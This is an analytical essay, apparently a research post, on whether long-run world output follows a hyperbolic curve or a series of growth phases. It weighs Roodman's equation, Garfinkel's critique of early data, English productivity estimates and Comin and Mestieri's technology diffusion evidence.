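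Roodman repeated the exercise, predicting each observation from earlier data only, which is close to what a log score requires. The estimates often failed to converge for the earliest dates but became stable around 1500. The pattern was more pronounced, with output above expectations in the first century of the industrial revolution and below them since 1960. Fitted to data up to 1700, the equation gives a p value of about 0.1 for output in 1820, which is surprising but not a serious failure by itself.

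Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that idea-driven models seem to fit the long-run GWP data well, and attributes the recent shortfall to a change in birth rates that ended the feedback from output to population after about 1880. This is plausible, but Roodman's equation would need more parameters to include this change and fit the recent slowdown.

The next table shows how much the results depend on the data.

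| Data | Scale effect B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Every figure lowered in line with its error band | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Every figure raised in line with its error band | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

B stays around one half throughout. The explosion date is less stable than the first three rows suggest. Adding the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the median date 16 years later, almost as many years as the new data cover. If the equation were right, new data should move the date earlier about as often as later. In the three-region example based on Lucas's model, which has no future explosion, the projected date moved later in the same way.

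The row for De Long's series, with a median of 2022, shows the effect of a different method for estimating early incomes. Between the years 1 and 1000, average income falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's series but rises from $404 to $494 in De Long's. Hanson used De Long's series and Roodman used different data, so their likelihoods would not be comparable even if both fits had them.

### Erdil's test and his concessions

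In the 2022 discussion, Erdil at first found it hard to understand why anybody took hyperbolic growth seriously. In reply, his critic challenged him to write down a rival model that assigned probabilities to whole histories, and let him choose the place, period and dataset.

The critic said that sums of exponentials had done worse whenever he tried them. The parameters differed completely between populations, and a curve fitted to data up to a given year predicted the next century badly. He gave no figures from these attempts, so they are limited evidence. He guessed that if both models were refitted every hundred years and used to forecast the next hundred, Roodman's equation would get a better total log score than Hanson's CES formula.

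His guess is plausible for Hanson's formula as it stands. Someone fitting it in 1800 would have had data on little besides the hunting and farming phases. At the farming growth rate of 0.08% a year, GWP would rise about 8% in a century, but it nearly quadrupled between 1820 and 1913. An industrial revolution has almost no probability under a phase model unless the model includes some chance that a new phase will begin.

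Erdil thought the critic might be right about the log score, but he cared more about predicting sudden accelerations. His proposed test is to estimate the chance that the world economy, having just doubled over some period, will grow more than eightfold over the next period of the same length. He expected a phase model to do better on this test than a hyperbolic model with the same number of parameters, even if the phase model's overall log score was worse.

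On a smooth hyperbola, only the scale effect matters. Over a period as long as the last doubling, output grows by a factor of

(2 − 2^B)^(−1/B)

Without shocks, Roodman's equation with B = 0.55 implies that output multiplies by 3.1 in the time its previous doubling took, at every date in history. This factor passes 8 when B reaches about 0.88, and at B = 1 output becomes infinite by the end of that period. With B = 0.55, the equation therefore needs a series of positive shocks to produce an eightfold rise, whereas a phase model can produce one whenever a much faster phase begins.

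The critic objected that the historical answer is almost always no. He thought it was yes in at most one case, and that even this case depended on guesses about early populations. Erdil counted two such cases, the beginnings of farming and of industry.

Roodman's series contains the industrial case. Output took about 420 years to double in the period ending in 1500, then grew tenfold by 1913. The doubling that ended in 1820 took about 200 years, and output rose about a hundredfold over the next 200. The doubling that ended in 1913 took only about 33 years, but output had not quite doubled again by 1950. The successes for 1500 and 1820 come from the same acceleration, so they hardly count as separate evidence. With one or two events, even doubling the probability of each would raise a model's log score by less than 1.5 units.

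Erdil eventually conceded that a sum of exponentials describes the transitions badly. He also thought a hyperbolic model would probably get the better log score on how a transition unfolds, even if distinct phases were real. He said he now better understood why people found the hyperbolic model convincing, but he still wouldn't trust it to predict a sudden acceleration.

They also disagreed about how to repair the hyperbolic model. The critic accepted that its errors come in runs and was willing to add a term that lets good or bad luck persist. This would probably improve the fit while adding only one parameter. Erdil warned against tuning such a term to recent history and then forecasting the next 50 or 100 years. His warning seems right, because the forecast would depend largely on how long the bad luck since 1960 lasts, and the record contains few similar periods to estimate that from.

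### Garfinkel's case against the early data

Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data can support such a test. *Does economic history point toward a singularity* examines Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

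Much of the early population data is guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2023) criticizes McEvedy and Jones's atlas, which Kremer and Roodman both use. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the local economy, so a growth theory that fits their figures may partly be fitting their beliefs about how economies grew.

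Guinnane adds that because the atlas rounds its figures, its errors differ from random scatter. A slowly growing population can keep the same rounded figure for centuries and then appear to jump.

Garfinkel estimated the exponent B from the population data, adding one date at a time. The estimate was not significantly above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, B was above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of the period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution, an exponential fitted the data better than a hyperbola with B = 1.

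Roodman objected that any positive B leads to an explosion, so testing whether B = 1 misses the main point, and Garfinkel agreed. Garfinkel's interval rules out Kremer's value of 1, but its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55. Data up to 1700 therefore do not seem to distinguish steady growth from moderately hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel also acknowledged that his regression handled random shocks more crudely than Roodman's equation does.

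Another of Garfinkel's arguments doesn't depend on that regression. Suppose an economy stands still until 1700 and then grows at a steady 2% a year. A regression over the whole period will give a B well above zero, because the economy is larger and grows faster after 1700. So an estimate of 0.55 from the full GWP series can't show that growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution. Roodman replied that a wrong model tends to leave patterns in its errors, and that Kremer had checked for these. But Roodman's own equation does leave such patterns, so this reply doesn't help his version much.

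Christiano defended early acceleration with arithmetic. If the world grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the preceding 10,000 years would mean 13,000-fold growth, far more than anyone believes. Growth must therefore have been slower before the year 1. But he accepted that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by half or more. If the world only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth over the preceding 10,000 years, which is much easier to believe.

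Roodman's GWP series is just as sensitive. It grows by 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.08% a year from then to 1500. If output in the year 1 were $140 billion instead of $78 billion, both rates would be 0.045% and the acceleration would disappear. HYDE's error band for that year extends to $137 billion. Roodman's check raises all the figures or lowers all of them, so it doesn't test the effect of changing one year alone.

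Christiano pointed out that discarding these centuries also removes evidence against the hyperbolic model. Growth in the first millennium CE was slower than the model predicts, and this is its worst period apart from the decades since 1960. He put more weight on the data after 1500, when growth kept accelerating and three successive exponentials fit very poorly. He roughly estimated that changes between 10,000 BCE and 1500 provide only a third of the evidence for distinguishing the two accounts.

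Garfinkel replied that even the later data are poor. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Maize and potatoes from the Americas may also have given Old World populations a one-off boost after 1500. Because industry spread unevenly between regions, he wouldn't expect the world's transition to look like a sum of exponentials. This is a reasonable defence of a phase change, but it makes the idea harder to test. A model that allows the transition to have almost any shape spreads its probability over many outcomes, so it gets a low log score whatever happens.

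Archaeology offers some independent evidence, because researchers can estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, from each period. In most of the graphs that Garfinkel examined, the population grew in a large burst around the beginning of intensive farming in a region, then levelled off or declined. A master's thesis by Alex Lintz, who worked with Garfinkel, found a similar pattern of a few jumps, long stagnation and no clear trend until the last few centuries, although Lintz describes the thesis as rushed.

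Christiano distrusts these estimates because human remains depend on how people live as well as how many there are. He also suspects that researchers may date intensive farming partly by the population burst it is supposed to explain. Garfinkel himself gives about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question. If the bursts are real and came at different times in different regions, they would fit a technology diffusion model rather well, with farming spreading much as industry did later.

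After the exchange, Garfinkel considered the hyperbolic and phase-change accounts about equally plausible. Cold Takes describes the record as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Roodman was also open to the idea that growth sped up in episodes, and said the radiocarbon evidence was his favourite part of Garfinkel's work.

### How to run a fair comparison

No published study appears to have scored a stochastic hyperbola against a phase or diffusion model on the same world series. Such a comparison would be feasible, and it should include some simpler models as well:

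| Model | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Constant growth with shocks | 2 |
| Roodman's equation | 4 |
| Roodman's equation with persistent luck | 5 |
| One gradual switch between two growth rates, with shocks | 5 |
| Erdil's random phases | 5 |
| Regions that start at different dates and catch up | 6 or 7 |

The single-switch model is included because of Garfinkel's argument. If it fit the data as well as Roodman's equation, we would learn little from the long record beyond the fact that growth sped up once.

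Each model would forecast world output a century ahead from 1500, 1600, 1700, 1800 and 1900, using only data up to the date of the forecast. Earlier starting dates are probably impractical, given Roodman's convergence problems. The models with phases, switches or regional takeoffs would need a rule, fixed before the forecasts begin, for how likely a new one is. Otherwise they would either miss the industrial revolution or include it through hindsight. The comparison with Roodman's equation would use only the regional model's world total. Its regional forecasts could be scored separately, since a single-economy model makes none.

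Five forecasts are very few. For their total to favour one model by 20 to 1, that model would have to assign each outcome about 1.8 times the probability its rival does, on average. Forecasting every recorded figure after 1500 would provide more cases, but many would fall in the twentieth century and reflect the same few booms and slumps.

The test should also account for measurement error. It could draw thousands of possible histories, varying each early figure separately within its error band rather than moving them all up or down together, and repeat the scoring for each history with both Roodman's series and De Long's. If the better-scoring model changed from one draw to the next, the early data would be too poor to show which model fits better, as Garfinkel suspects.

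A simulation could show beforehand whether the test is worth running. Erdil's critic proposed drawing about ten histories from Roodman's equation and fitting Hanson's formula to them. He expected the simulated histories to look about as much like a series of phases as the real one does. Erdil agreed that the experiment was worth doing. A larger version would generate a thousand histories from each model, score every model on all of them, and count how often the best score goes to a model that didn't generate the history. If a phase model scored best on a third of the histories generated by a hyperbolic model, then scoring best on the real record would be very weak evidence for it.

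## Whether growth in the leading regions rose gradually or in a step

We may never be able to tell from world totals which account is right, but the two also predict different growth patterns in the leading regions. If world growth rose gradually only because regions took off at different dates, growth in the first region to take off should have risen in a fairly sharp step. If growth instead rises with the size of the world economy, growth in the leading regions should have been rising for centuries before the industrial revolution and kept rising afterwards.

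In Lucas's first model, the leader's growth rate rises in a single step, from 0% before 1800 to 2% from then on. Roodman's preferred estimates instead imply a gradual rise in the systematic growth of world output, from about 0.3% a year in 1500 to 0.4% in 1700, 0.6% in 1820, 1.7% in 1950 and 7% in 2019. The rise before 1820 is so small that it could easily go undetected in medieval data. Most of the predicted acceleration comes after 1950, when the data are good, so recent growth at the frontier is a more severe test of the hyperbolic account than anything in the eighteenth century.

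### British output and British income

In a 2022 exchange, Erdil's critic cited a study of British GDP in the *European Review of Economic History*. Total output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by about 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. Growth was closer to 1% around 1781 and passed 3% later in the twentieth century.

The early growth rate of 0.6% a year is hard to reconcile with a step. At that rate, output doubles in about 115 years, while the critic put the doubling time of other farming societies at more than a thousand years. Either the new phase had not begun by 1476 and Britain was growing very fast for a farming economy, or it had begun and the transition took at least three centuries.

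Some of this growth was recovery from the plague. England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450, so recovering that loss could at most have doubled output. But growth of 0.6% a year for 305 years is a sixfold rise. Without that doubling, growth would still have been nearly 0.4% a year.

Total output and income per person can give quite different pictures of the same economy, because

growth of output = growth of population + growth of income per person

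Suppose output grows by 0.6% a year throughout, while population grows by 0.6% a year until 1650 and then stops growing. Income per person is flat until 1650 and then grows by 0.6% a year, a sharp break even though output growth never changed. Something like this seems to have misled Erdil, who took a clear break in British income per person in the mid-seventeenth century as evidence of a phase change. When he saw that total GDP had no such break, he suspected that the English Civil War had disturbed a smoother trend.

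Newer estimates of early income per person also suggest a more gradual rise. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered earlier estimates of growth during the industrial revolution (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021, *When Did Growth Begin?*). Britain must therefore have been richer by the mid-eighteenth century than historians had thought, so more of its growth came before then. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published estimates of British GDP per person back to 1270, which show slow but steady growth from the start.

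### When English productivity began to grow

Output and income per person don't measure technology directly, because both also depend on population. Output can grow when the population grows, and income per person can rise when a plague reduces the population. Bouscasse and colleagues try to remove both effects by estimating English productivity from wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured series for the period.

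They start from a labour demand curve like the one implied by Kremer's production equation:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log labour

The slope α measures how far wages fall when more people work the same land. Using the Black Death as an experiment and comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s gives α = 0.70, so halving the population raises wages by about 62% if productivity stays the same. The comparison skips the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level.

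With α known, any change in wages that population cannot explain counts as a change in productivity. Wages rose as population halved between 1300 and 1450, then fell as population recovered between 1450 and 1600. By 1630 England had almost exactly the same wages and population as in 1300, so productivity could not have grown much in between. After that, wages and population rose together.

The estimates below are growth rates per decade, with 95% ranges for the simple model. The fuller model adds capital and lets land become less important in production after 1760.

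| Period | Simple model | Fuller model |
|---|---|---|
| 1250 to 1600 | 0% (−1% to 2%) | 0% |
| 1600 to about 1800 | 4% (2% to 9%) | 2% |
| From 1810 | 19% (17% to 22%) | 5% |

In both models, productivity growth begins about two centuries before the usual date of the industrial revolution, which counts against a single step around 1800. But the growth follows a 350-year standstill, so it isn't obviously a smooth acceleration either.

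These figures allow a rough comparison with Roodman's equation. In a Malthusian economy with constant income, productivity grows at α times the growth rate of output. With α = 0.70, his world growth rates imply productivity growth of about 1.9% a decade in 1300 and 2.8% in 1700. The first figure is at the upper end of the range for medieval England, and the second is between the two estimates for 1600 to 1800. The medieval standstill is therefore mild evidence against a hyperbola with B = 0.55, but not against a slower one. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the 0.4% a decade implied by Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 is well within their range.

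The method also limits what the estimates can show about the shape of the rise, because the model allows only a constant average rate within each period and a jump between periods. A smooth acceleration would therefore appear as steps. Bouscasse and colleagues fix the jump in 1810 by assumption and estimate only the earlier date from the data. The most likely date is 1600, but in the simple model the probability of a break before 1640 is only 60%, and before 1680 it is 73%. When they divide the simple model's middle period, productivity growth is 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. This looks more like a slow climb than a jump, though the differences are small.

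The growth rates in *When Did Growth Begin?* have also changed between versions, though the starting date of 1600 has not. The 2023 version (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2023) gave 3% a decade from 1600 to 1760 and 6% from 1770. The published version (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) gives 2% a decade after 1600, as does the 2024 revision, which is the source of the table.

Other researchers get different results from different data. In Gregory Clark's series, which combines wages, rents and returns on capital, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Robert Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a rise of 96% for the whole economy. They find some support for their date in a study by Patrick Wallis and colleagues, in which the share of English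 workers in farming began a long decline around 1600.

Using wages alone would put the start of growth much later. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was rising, because rapid population growth pushed them down.

### From land to coal

The two models differ on how much productivity growth rose after 1810, which matters for the argument about steps. It rises nearly fivefold in the simple model but two and a half times in the fuller model, where much of the extra output comes from the falling importance of land. Coal removed the limit that land had placed on energy, since most energy before steam power came from people, animals and firewood, which all need land for food, fodder or trees.

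Someone who believes in growth phases could fairly object that the fuller model only renames the step, since a move from an economy limited by land to one that runs on coal is just the sort of change that could start a new phase. Energy use allows a separate check on how sudden the change was. The growth rates below are calculated from figures for England and Wales by the historian E. A. Wrigley, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce.

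| Period | Growth of all energy use per year | Growth of coal use per year | Coal's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560–1700 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 61% |
| 1750–1800 | 1.6% | 2.2% | 79% |
| 1800–1850 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 92% |

Energy use accelerated between 1750 and 1850, but not before. Coal already made up half of all energy used in 1700, so the switch to coal was well under way decades before total energy use began to grow faster.

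Part of the later acceleration comes from the changing mix of fuels. Energy from other sources grew by less than 1% a year throughout, so total growth rose as their share shrank. World growth can speed up in the same way when a fast-growing region becomes a larger part of the total. The idea of staggered starts can therefore apply within Britain, with cotton industrialising before pottery and Lancashire before Sussex. Erdil's account is consistent with the slow British transition if each trade or county switched suddenly.

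However, this defence makes the frontier test much harder to fail, because no national series could count against a step if a gradual national curve can always be the sum of sudden local changes. The defence needs evidence from individual industries or places. Coal doesn't provide it, because coal use also accelerated gradually, growing faster in each successive half-century after 1750.

### France as a stand-in for the frontier

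Roodman fitted his equation to France's income as well as to the world total. The French income estimates from 1280 onwards are based on wages and prices in documents such as those for work on Chartres Cathedral. The series has one estimate for the Roman period, for the year 1. For 10,000 and 5000 BCE, it uses his figures for average world income rather than French data.

The fit gives a scale effect B of 0.945 (standard error 0.262) and a median explosion year of 2065 (standard error 43 years). The range within two standard errors of that year is 1979 to 2151, which starts forty years before the data end. Such a wide range is not surprising with only 21 observations.

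The test against exponential growth gives a p value of 0.016. Letting the growth rate depend on size raises the log likelihood by 2.9, compared with 31 for world output. That is enough to justify one extra parameter but far from overwhelming. As with world output, a single step up in the growth rate could pass this test just as well. The errors also come in runs (p = 0.047 for the hypothesis that they don't).

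Roodman says that the equation fits income per person worse than it fits world output. The reason is easy to see in the French figures, which are in 2011 dollars:

| Period | Income at start | Income at end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1300 | 1,050 | 1,469 | 0.03% |
| 1300–1400 | 1,469 | 1,853 | 0.2% |
| 1400–1820 | 1,853 | 1,867 | 0% |
| 1820–1870 | 1,867 | 3,086 | 1.0% |
| 1870–1913 | 3,086 | 5,733 | 1.5% |
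| 1913–1950 | 5,733 | 8,531 | 1.1% |
| 1950–1973 | 8,531 | 21,097 | 4.0% |
| 1973–2000 | 21,097 | 33,967 | 1.8% |
| 2000–2019 | 33,967 | 38,911 | 0.7% |

French income did not grow for four centuries and then grew by 1% a year, which is about as close to a step as historical data are likely to come. The fitted equation gives systematic growth of only 0.15% a year in 1820 and 2.7% in 2000, the latter almost four times the actual average over the following two decades.

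The equation also fails when started in the distant past. In 10,000 BCE, with income at $658, it implies growth of about 0.035% a year. Even without acceleration, this would have multiplied income more than thirtyfold by the year 1. In the median simulation of France starting in 10,000 BCE, income therefore explodes by about 6700 BCE. The equation models income alone and leaves out the Malthusian population growth that would hold income down, so it can't reproduce a long standstill.

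But these failures don't establish the step account, because France was not at the frontier. In 1820 French income was little more than half of Britain's. Growth of 1% a year after 1820 may be the first stage of catching up, and the 4% a year after 1950 almost certainly was catch-up growth. Under both accounts, a late starter should show a step. The French series is therefore probably less useful than the British one as evidence about the frontier, even though Roodman fitted his equation to the French series.

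### Two centuries of American growth

The record of the United States is the hardest to reconcile with the hyperbolic account. Income per person there grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1820 to 2016, a 27-fold rise overall. World output grew about ninetyfold over the same period. With B = 0.55, that increase should have made growth about twelve times as fast.

Erdil doubted that a hyperbolic model could explain two centuries of nearly constant growth except as a coincidence. His critic replied that the constancy is overstated, and that Britain represents the nineteenth-century frontier better than the United States, which was still catching up and expanding into new territory. The critic cited figures for British income per person of about £2,300 in 1800, £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000. By these figures, income grew 0.8% a year in the first century and 1.6% in the second.

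The critic admitted that the growth rate had only doubled, whereas hyperbolic models implied roughly a fourfold increase. The gap is smaller with Roodman's scale effect of 0.55. World output rose about 5.6-fold between 1850 and 1950, the midpoints of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which implies that the growth rate would rise about 2.6-fold (5.6^0.55), not far from the observed doubling.

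Shorter periods are less encouraging. These growth rates of income per person come from Bolt and van Zanden's figures:

| Period | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 1.1% | – |
| 1870–1950 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 1950–2016 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

British growth slowed after 1870 and sped up only after 1950. Following the leading country, Britain until 1870 and the United States afterwards, gives a smoother series in which growth rises from 1.1% to 1.5% to 1.9%. This acceleration is real, but picking the leader in hindsight exaggerates it slightly, since the United States was still overtaking Britain in the 1870s.

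The acceleration is also much weaker than Roodman's equation implies. World output grew about 23-fold between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, while the frontier's growth rate rose by two thirds. This corresponds to a scale effect of about 0.16. Roodman's theory gives almost the same value, 0.15, if ideas get harder to find as quickly as they have in the United States since 1930. The agreement may be partly luck, but both calculations suggest that scale has mattered much less at the modern frontier than in the long world series.

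The acceleration also seems to have stopped. American income per person grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 1970, but by only about 1.7% a year between 1970 and 2016.

Falling birth rates could explain this. In Kremer's model, once richer families have fewer children, productivity can settle into a steady growth rate proportional to population growth.

The timing partly fits, since world population growth peaked in 1968 and American growth slowed soon afterwards. The size of the earlier change fits less well. By Roodman's figures, world population grew by 0.9% a year from 1870 to 1950 and by 1.6% from 1950 to 2016, so productivity growth should eventually have almost doubled, but American income growth rose by less than a third. Kremer's formula describes the long run, and new ideas may take decades to affect incomes, so the contradiction is weak. Still, anyone who gives this reply accepts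 that the hyperbola stopped describing growth at the frontier some time ago.

Roodman also questions whether steady growth should be the default assumption, since standard models produce it only because they assume it. If every input depends on output, steady growth requires the parameters to balance exactly. He therefore thinks it is hard to rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from accelerating growth, or a transition to something slower.

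The argument about exact balance is weaker than it sounds, because American growth only has to look constant for two hundred years, and a weak scale effect would allow that. In the one-variable equation, perfectly constant growth requires B = 0. But if B were 0.05, a 27-fold rise in income would raise the growth rate by only 18%, say from 1.6% to 1.9%. Wars and depressions would easily hide such a drift. Even if economists can't explain why B should be small, that isn't a reason to expect it to be 0.55.

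### Nielsen's regional hyperbolas

Ron Nielsen goes much further than Roodman or Kremer, claiming that output in every region of Maddison's data followed a hyperbola and that no region ever had a takeoff. If he were right, there would be no regional steps for a technology diffusion model to explain.

When B = 1, the reciprocal of output falls in a straight line. Nielsen therefore plots these reciprocals, finds lines that look straight, and concludes that the industrial revolution did not change the path of growth.

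A straight line through the reciprocals is weak evidence that growth rose gradually, because there are so few points. Maddison gives only six world figures before 1870, and the regional figures are no better. If an imaginary economy grew by 0.3% a year until 1820 and by 1.5% a year afterwards, a straight line fitted to the reciprocals of its output in 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913 would account for 98.7% of their variation, even though growth suddenly became five times as fast. The plot also compresses the modern period near the bottom, since the reciprocal in this example loses more than 60% of its starting value by 1820.

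The choice of dates also makes the fits look better. Growth in the twentieth century eventually falls below any such hyperbola, so Nielsen has to end each line before that happens. A researcher who picks the start and end after seeing the data can usually find a stretch that looks straight. A fairer test would fix the range in advance and check how well the fit predicts the next observation. Roodman judged the regional data too sparse even for his own method, which at least produces standard errors.

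A smooth curve for total output is also compatible with a takeoff in income per person, because growth can shift from population to income. Nielsen could answer that income per person is the ratio of two hyperbolas, one for output and one for population, and that such a ratio can stay nearly flat for centuries before it rises sharply. But French income per person did not grow between 1400 and 1820, then rose by 65% by 1870. Even if the data are wrong and it really rose by 25% over those first four centuries, two simple hyperbolas could match both increases only if French output became infinite around 1888.

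## Why other regions started later

A model of growth at the frontier doesn't explain why China and India took off more than a century after Britain. Roodman's equation describes a single economy, so it can't address the question, and Lucas's first model doesn't explain what holds the late starters back. Better evidence comes from records of when countries began using particular machines and how heavily they used them.

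### Reading a diffusion curve

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri use data on 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The technologies range from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, which the paper dates to 1983, and include railways, telephones, tractors and heart surgery.

For each country, they plot the use of a technology relative to the size of the economy, such as the number of telephone lines divided by GDP, on a log scale. The curves usually rise steeply and then flatten, with much the same shape across countries but different positions. A curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later, so the horizontal shift gives the *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. A curve lies lower if the country uses the technology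 less even long after it has arrived, so the vertical shift gives the *intensity of use*.

Leaving out adjustments for wages and for trends shared by groups of countries, the curve is

log(use / GDP) = v + c × t + b × ln(t − τ − D)

Here τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag and v is the vertical position. The constants b and c are the same in every country. A country has had the technology for t − τ − D years, and the last term grows at a rate of b divided by that number. It therefore grows ten times as fast 5 years after adoption as 50 years after. Comin and Mestieri can infer when a country started from how quickly its curve is flattening, even if its records begin some years later.

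This method works only if the curve has the same shape in every country. The study estimated the shape from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and applied it to the other countries. When the shape was allowed to vary, the data were compatible with the common shape in 94% of cases. But the study discarded about a third of its 1,841 curves because they implied adoption dates that were impossible or very imprecise.

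### Shorter lags and lower use

The average adoption lag is 42 years overall, but 130 years for spindles, 49 for telephones, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. A spinning machine invented in 1779 therefore reached the average country in the sample only around 1909.

Comin and Mestieri compare 17 "Western" countries, a group that follows Maddison and includes Japan, with the rest of the world. Their fitted trends imply the following averages:

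| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

New technologies now reach poorer countries almost as soon as they reach rich ones, but poorer countries use them much less. An earlier version of the study with the same title (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) gives two examples. Indonesia adopted steam and motor ships 131 years after Britain, while Vietnam adopted personal computers only 11 years after the United States. Yet relative to GDP, Indonesia's long-run use of these ships was about 40% of Britain's, and Vietnam's use of computers was only about 20% of America's.

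These figures divide technology use by GDP, so they already allow for poor countries being able to afford less of everything. They could still be misleading if people spend a larger share of their income on new technology as they get richer. Comin and Mestieri estimated that people do, but allowing for this only slightly weakened the downward trend in intensity.

Intensity of use can also be expressed as a lag in years, regardless of when a country first adopted the technology. Comin and Mestieri's (2013) handbook chapter, *Technology Diffusion: Measurement, Causes and Consequences*, reports that Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. The chapter also cites Gregory Clark's work on cotton mills around 1910, which found that how intensively mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity differences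 between countries.

The trend in lags is much clearer than the trend in intensity. Outside the West, a technology's year of invention accounts for 41% of the variation in the logarithm of the lag, but only 11% of the variation in the logarithm of intensity. However, part of the fall in lags may be an artefact of when the data end. Data that end in the early 2000s can't include a 50-year lag for a technology invented in 1983, and they leave out countries that had not yet adopted it.

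A separate dataset also shows newer technologies spreading faster. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level in a country. In the fitted trend, this time fell from 44 years for a technology first sold in 1743 to about 7 years for one first sold in 2011. Because each country is measured against its own eventual level, a technology can spread quickly in a country and still be used very little there.

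Greene and colleagues also find that how fast a technology spreads depends more on the kind of technology than on the kind of country. Small, cheap, standardised products spread fastest. Countries with more capable governments adopted technologies faster, but spending on research made no significant difference. No combination of characteristics accounted for more than 32% of the variation, so chance and local history could explain much of the rest.

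### How delays became income gaps

Techniques had always taken time to spread, so it may seem odd that incomes diverged so much only after 1800. The reason is that a delay costs more when the frontier is moving fast. If income at the frontier grows at rate g, a country that gets every technique L years later has an income lower by a factor of

e^(−g × L)

A 42-year delay makes a country 8% poorer if growth is 0.2% a year, roughly the rate in Western Europe before 1800, and 57% poorer if growth is 2%.

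Comin and Mestieri include this effect in a simulation. They raise frontier growth from 0.2% to 2% in a single step in 1765, the year they give for James Watt's steam engine, and let lags and intensity follow the trends in the data. In the simulation, growth stays slow until about 1830 in Western countries and about 1870 elsewhere, because new techniques first have to arrive and then make up a substantial part of production.

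The average income of Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, so the gap widened about 3.9-fold. In Comin and Mestieri's simulation it widened 2.95-fold, so they conclude that the spread of technology accounts for about 75% of the divergence. The estimate in the 2013 version of their paper was 80%, or 67% if demand for technology rises faster than income.

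They also ran the simulation with some of the trends switched off:

| What changes after 1765 | How much the income gap widens by 2000 |
|---|---|
| Only the frontier speeds up | 2.1-fold |
| Lags also shrink, but intensity stays the same | Hardly at all |
| Intensity also diverges, but lags stay the same | 3.5-fold |
| Lags shrink and intensity diverges | 2.95-fold |
| Historical record | 3.9-fold |

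The first row follows almost directly from the formula. When growth rises by 1.8 percentage points, a 42-year difference in adoption lags widens the income gap by a factor of e^(0.018 × 42), or about 2.1. Lags account for about half of the simulated widening up to 1900. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags helped poorer countries, and incomes continued to diverge only because the difference in how much countries used new technologies grew.

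The 75% figure is not a causal share, because Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity reflects anything that keeps people from using a technology, such as taxes, a lack of credit, industries that block competitors or, for cars and trucks, bad roads. They don't try to explain why intensity diverged. Still, their result makes it hard to argue that poor countries stayed poor in the twentieth century mainly because modern technology had not reached them.

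Differences in how intensively countries use new techniques also help explain why Lucas's catch-up formula greatly overestimates India's growth since 1950. Countries that obtain new techniques quickly but use them only a quarter as intensively as Western countries would not catch up in the way Lucas describes.

The simulation is less successful on dates and levels. It starts with too large a gap in 1820, when it puts Western incomes at 2.5 times those of the rest, and then widens the gap too little. Its close match for 2000 is partly due to these two errors cancelling out. In the simulation, growth outside the West takes off around 1870 on average, but China and India took off only around 1950, and average lags can't account for the eighty-year difference. Counting Japan as Western also makes the divergence look larger, because it removes the most successful late starter from the other group.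 However, the simulation gives fairly similar results when Comin and Mestieri divide countries by income or by continent.

### From British mills to European industry

To keep its techniques at home, Britain banned skilled artisans from taking their trades abroad until 1824 and restricted exports of many machines until 1843, but neither measure stopped the techniques from spreading. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, had spinning machinery running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, and the Lancashire mechanic William Cockerill was building textile machines in Belgium by about 1800. The last restrictions ended 64 years after the invention of the spinning mule. The average adoption lag for spindles was about twice that long, so the restrictions can't explain most of the delay even where they worked.

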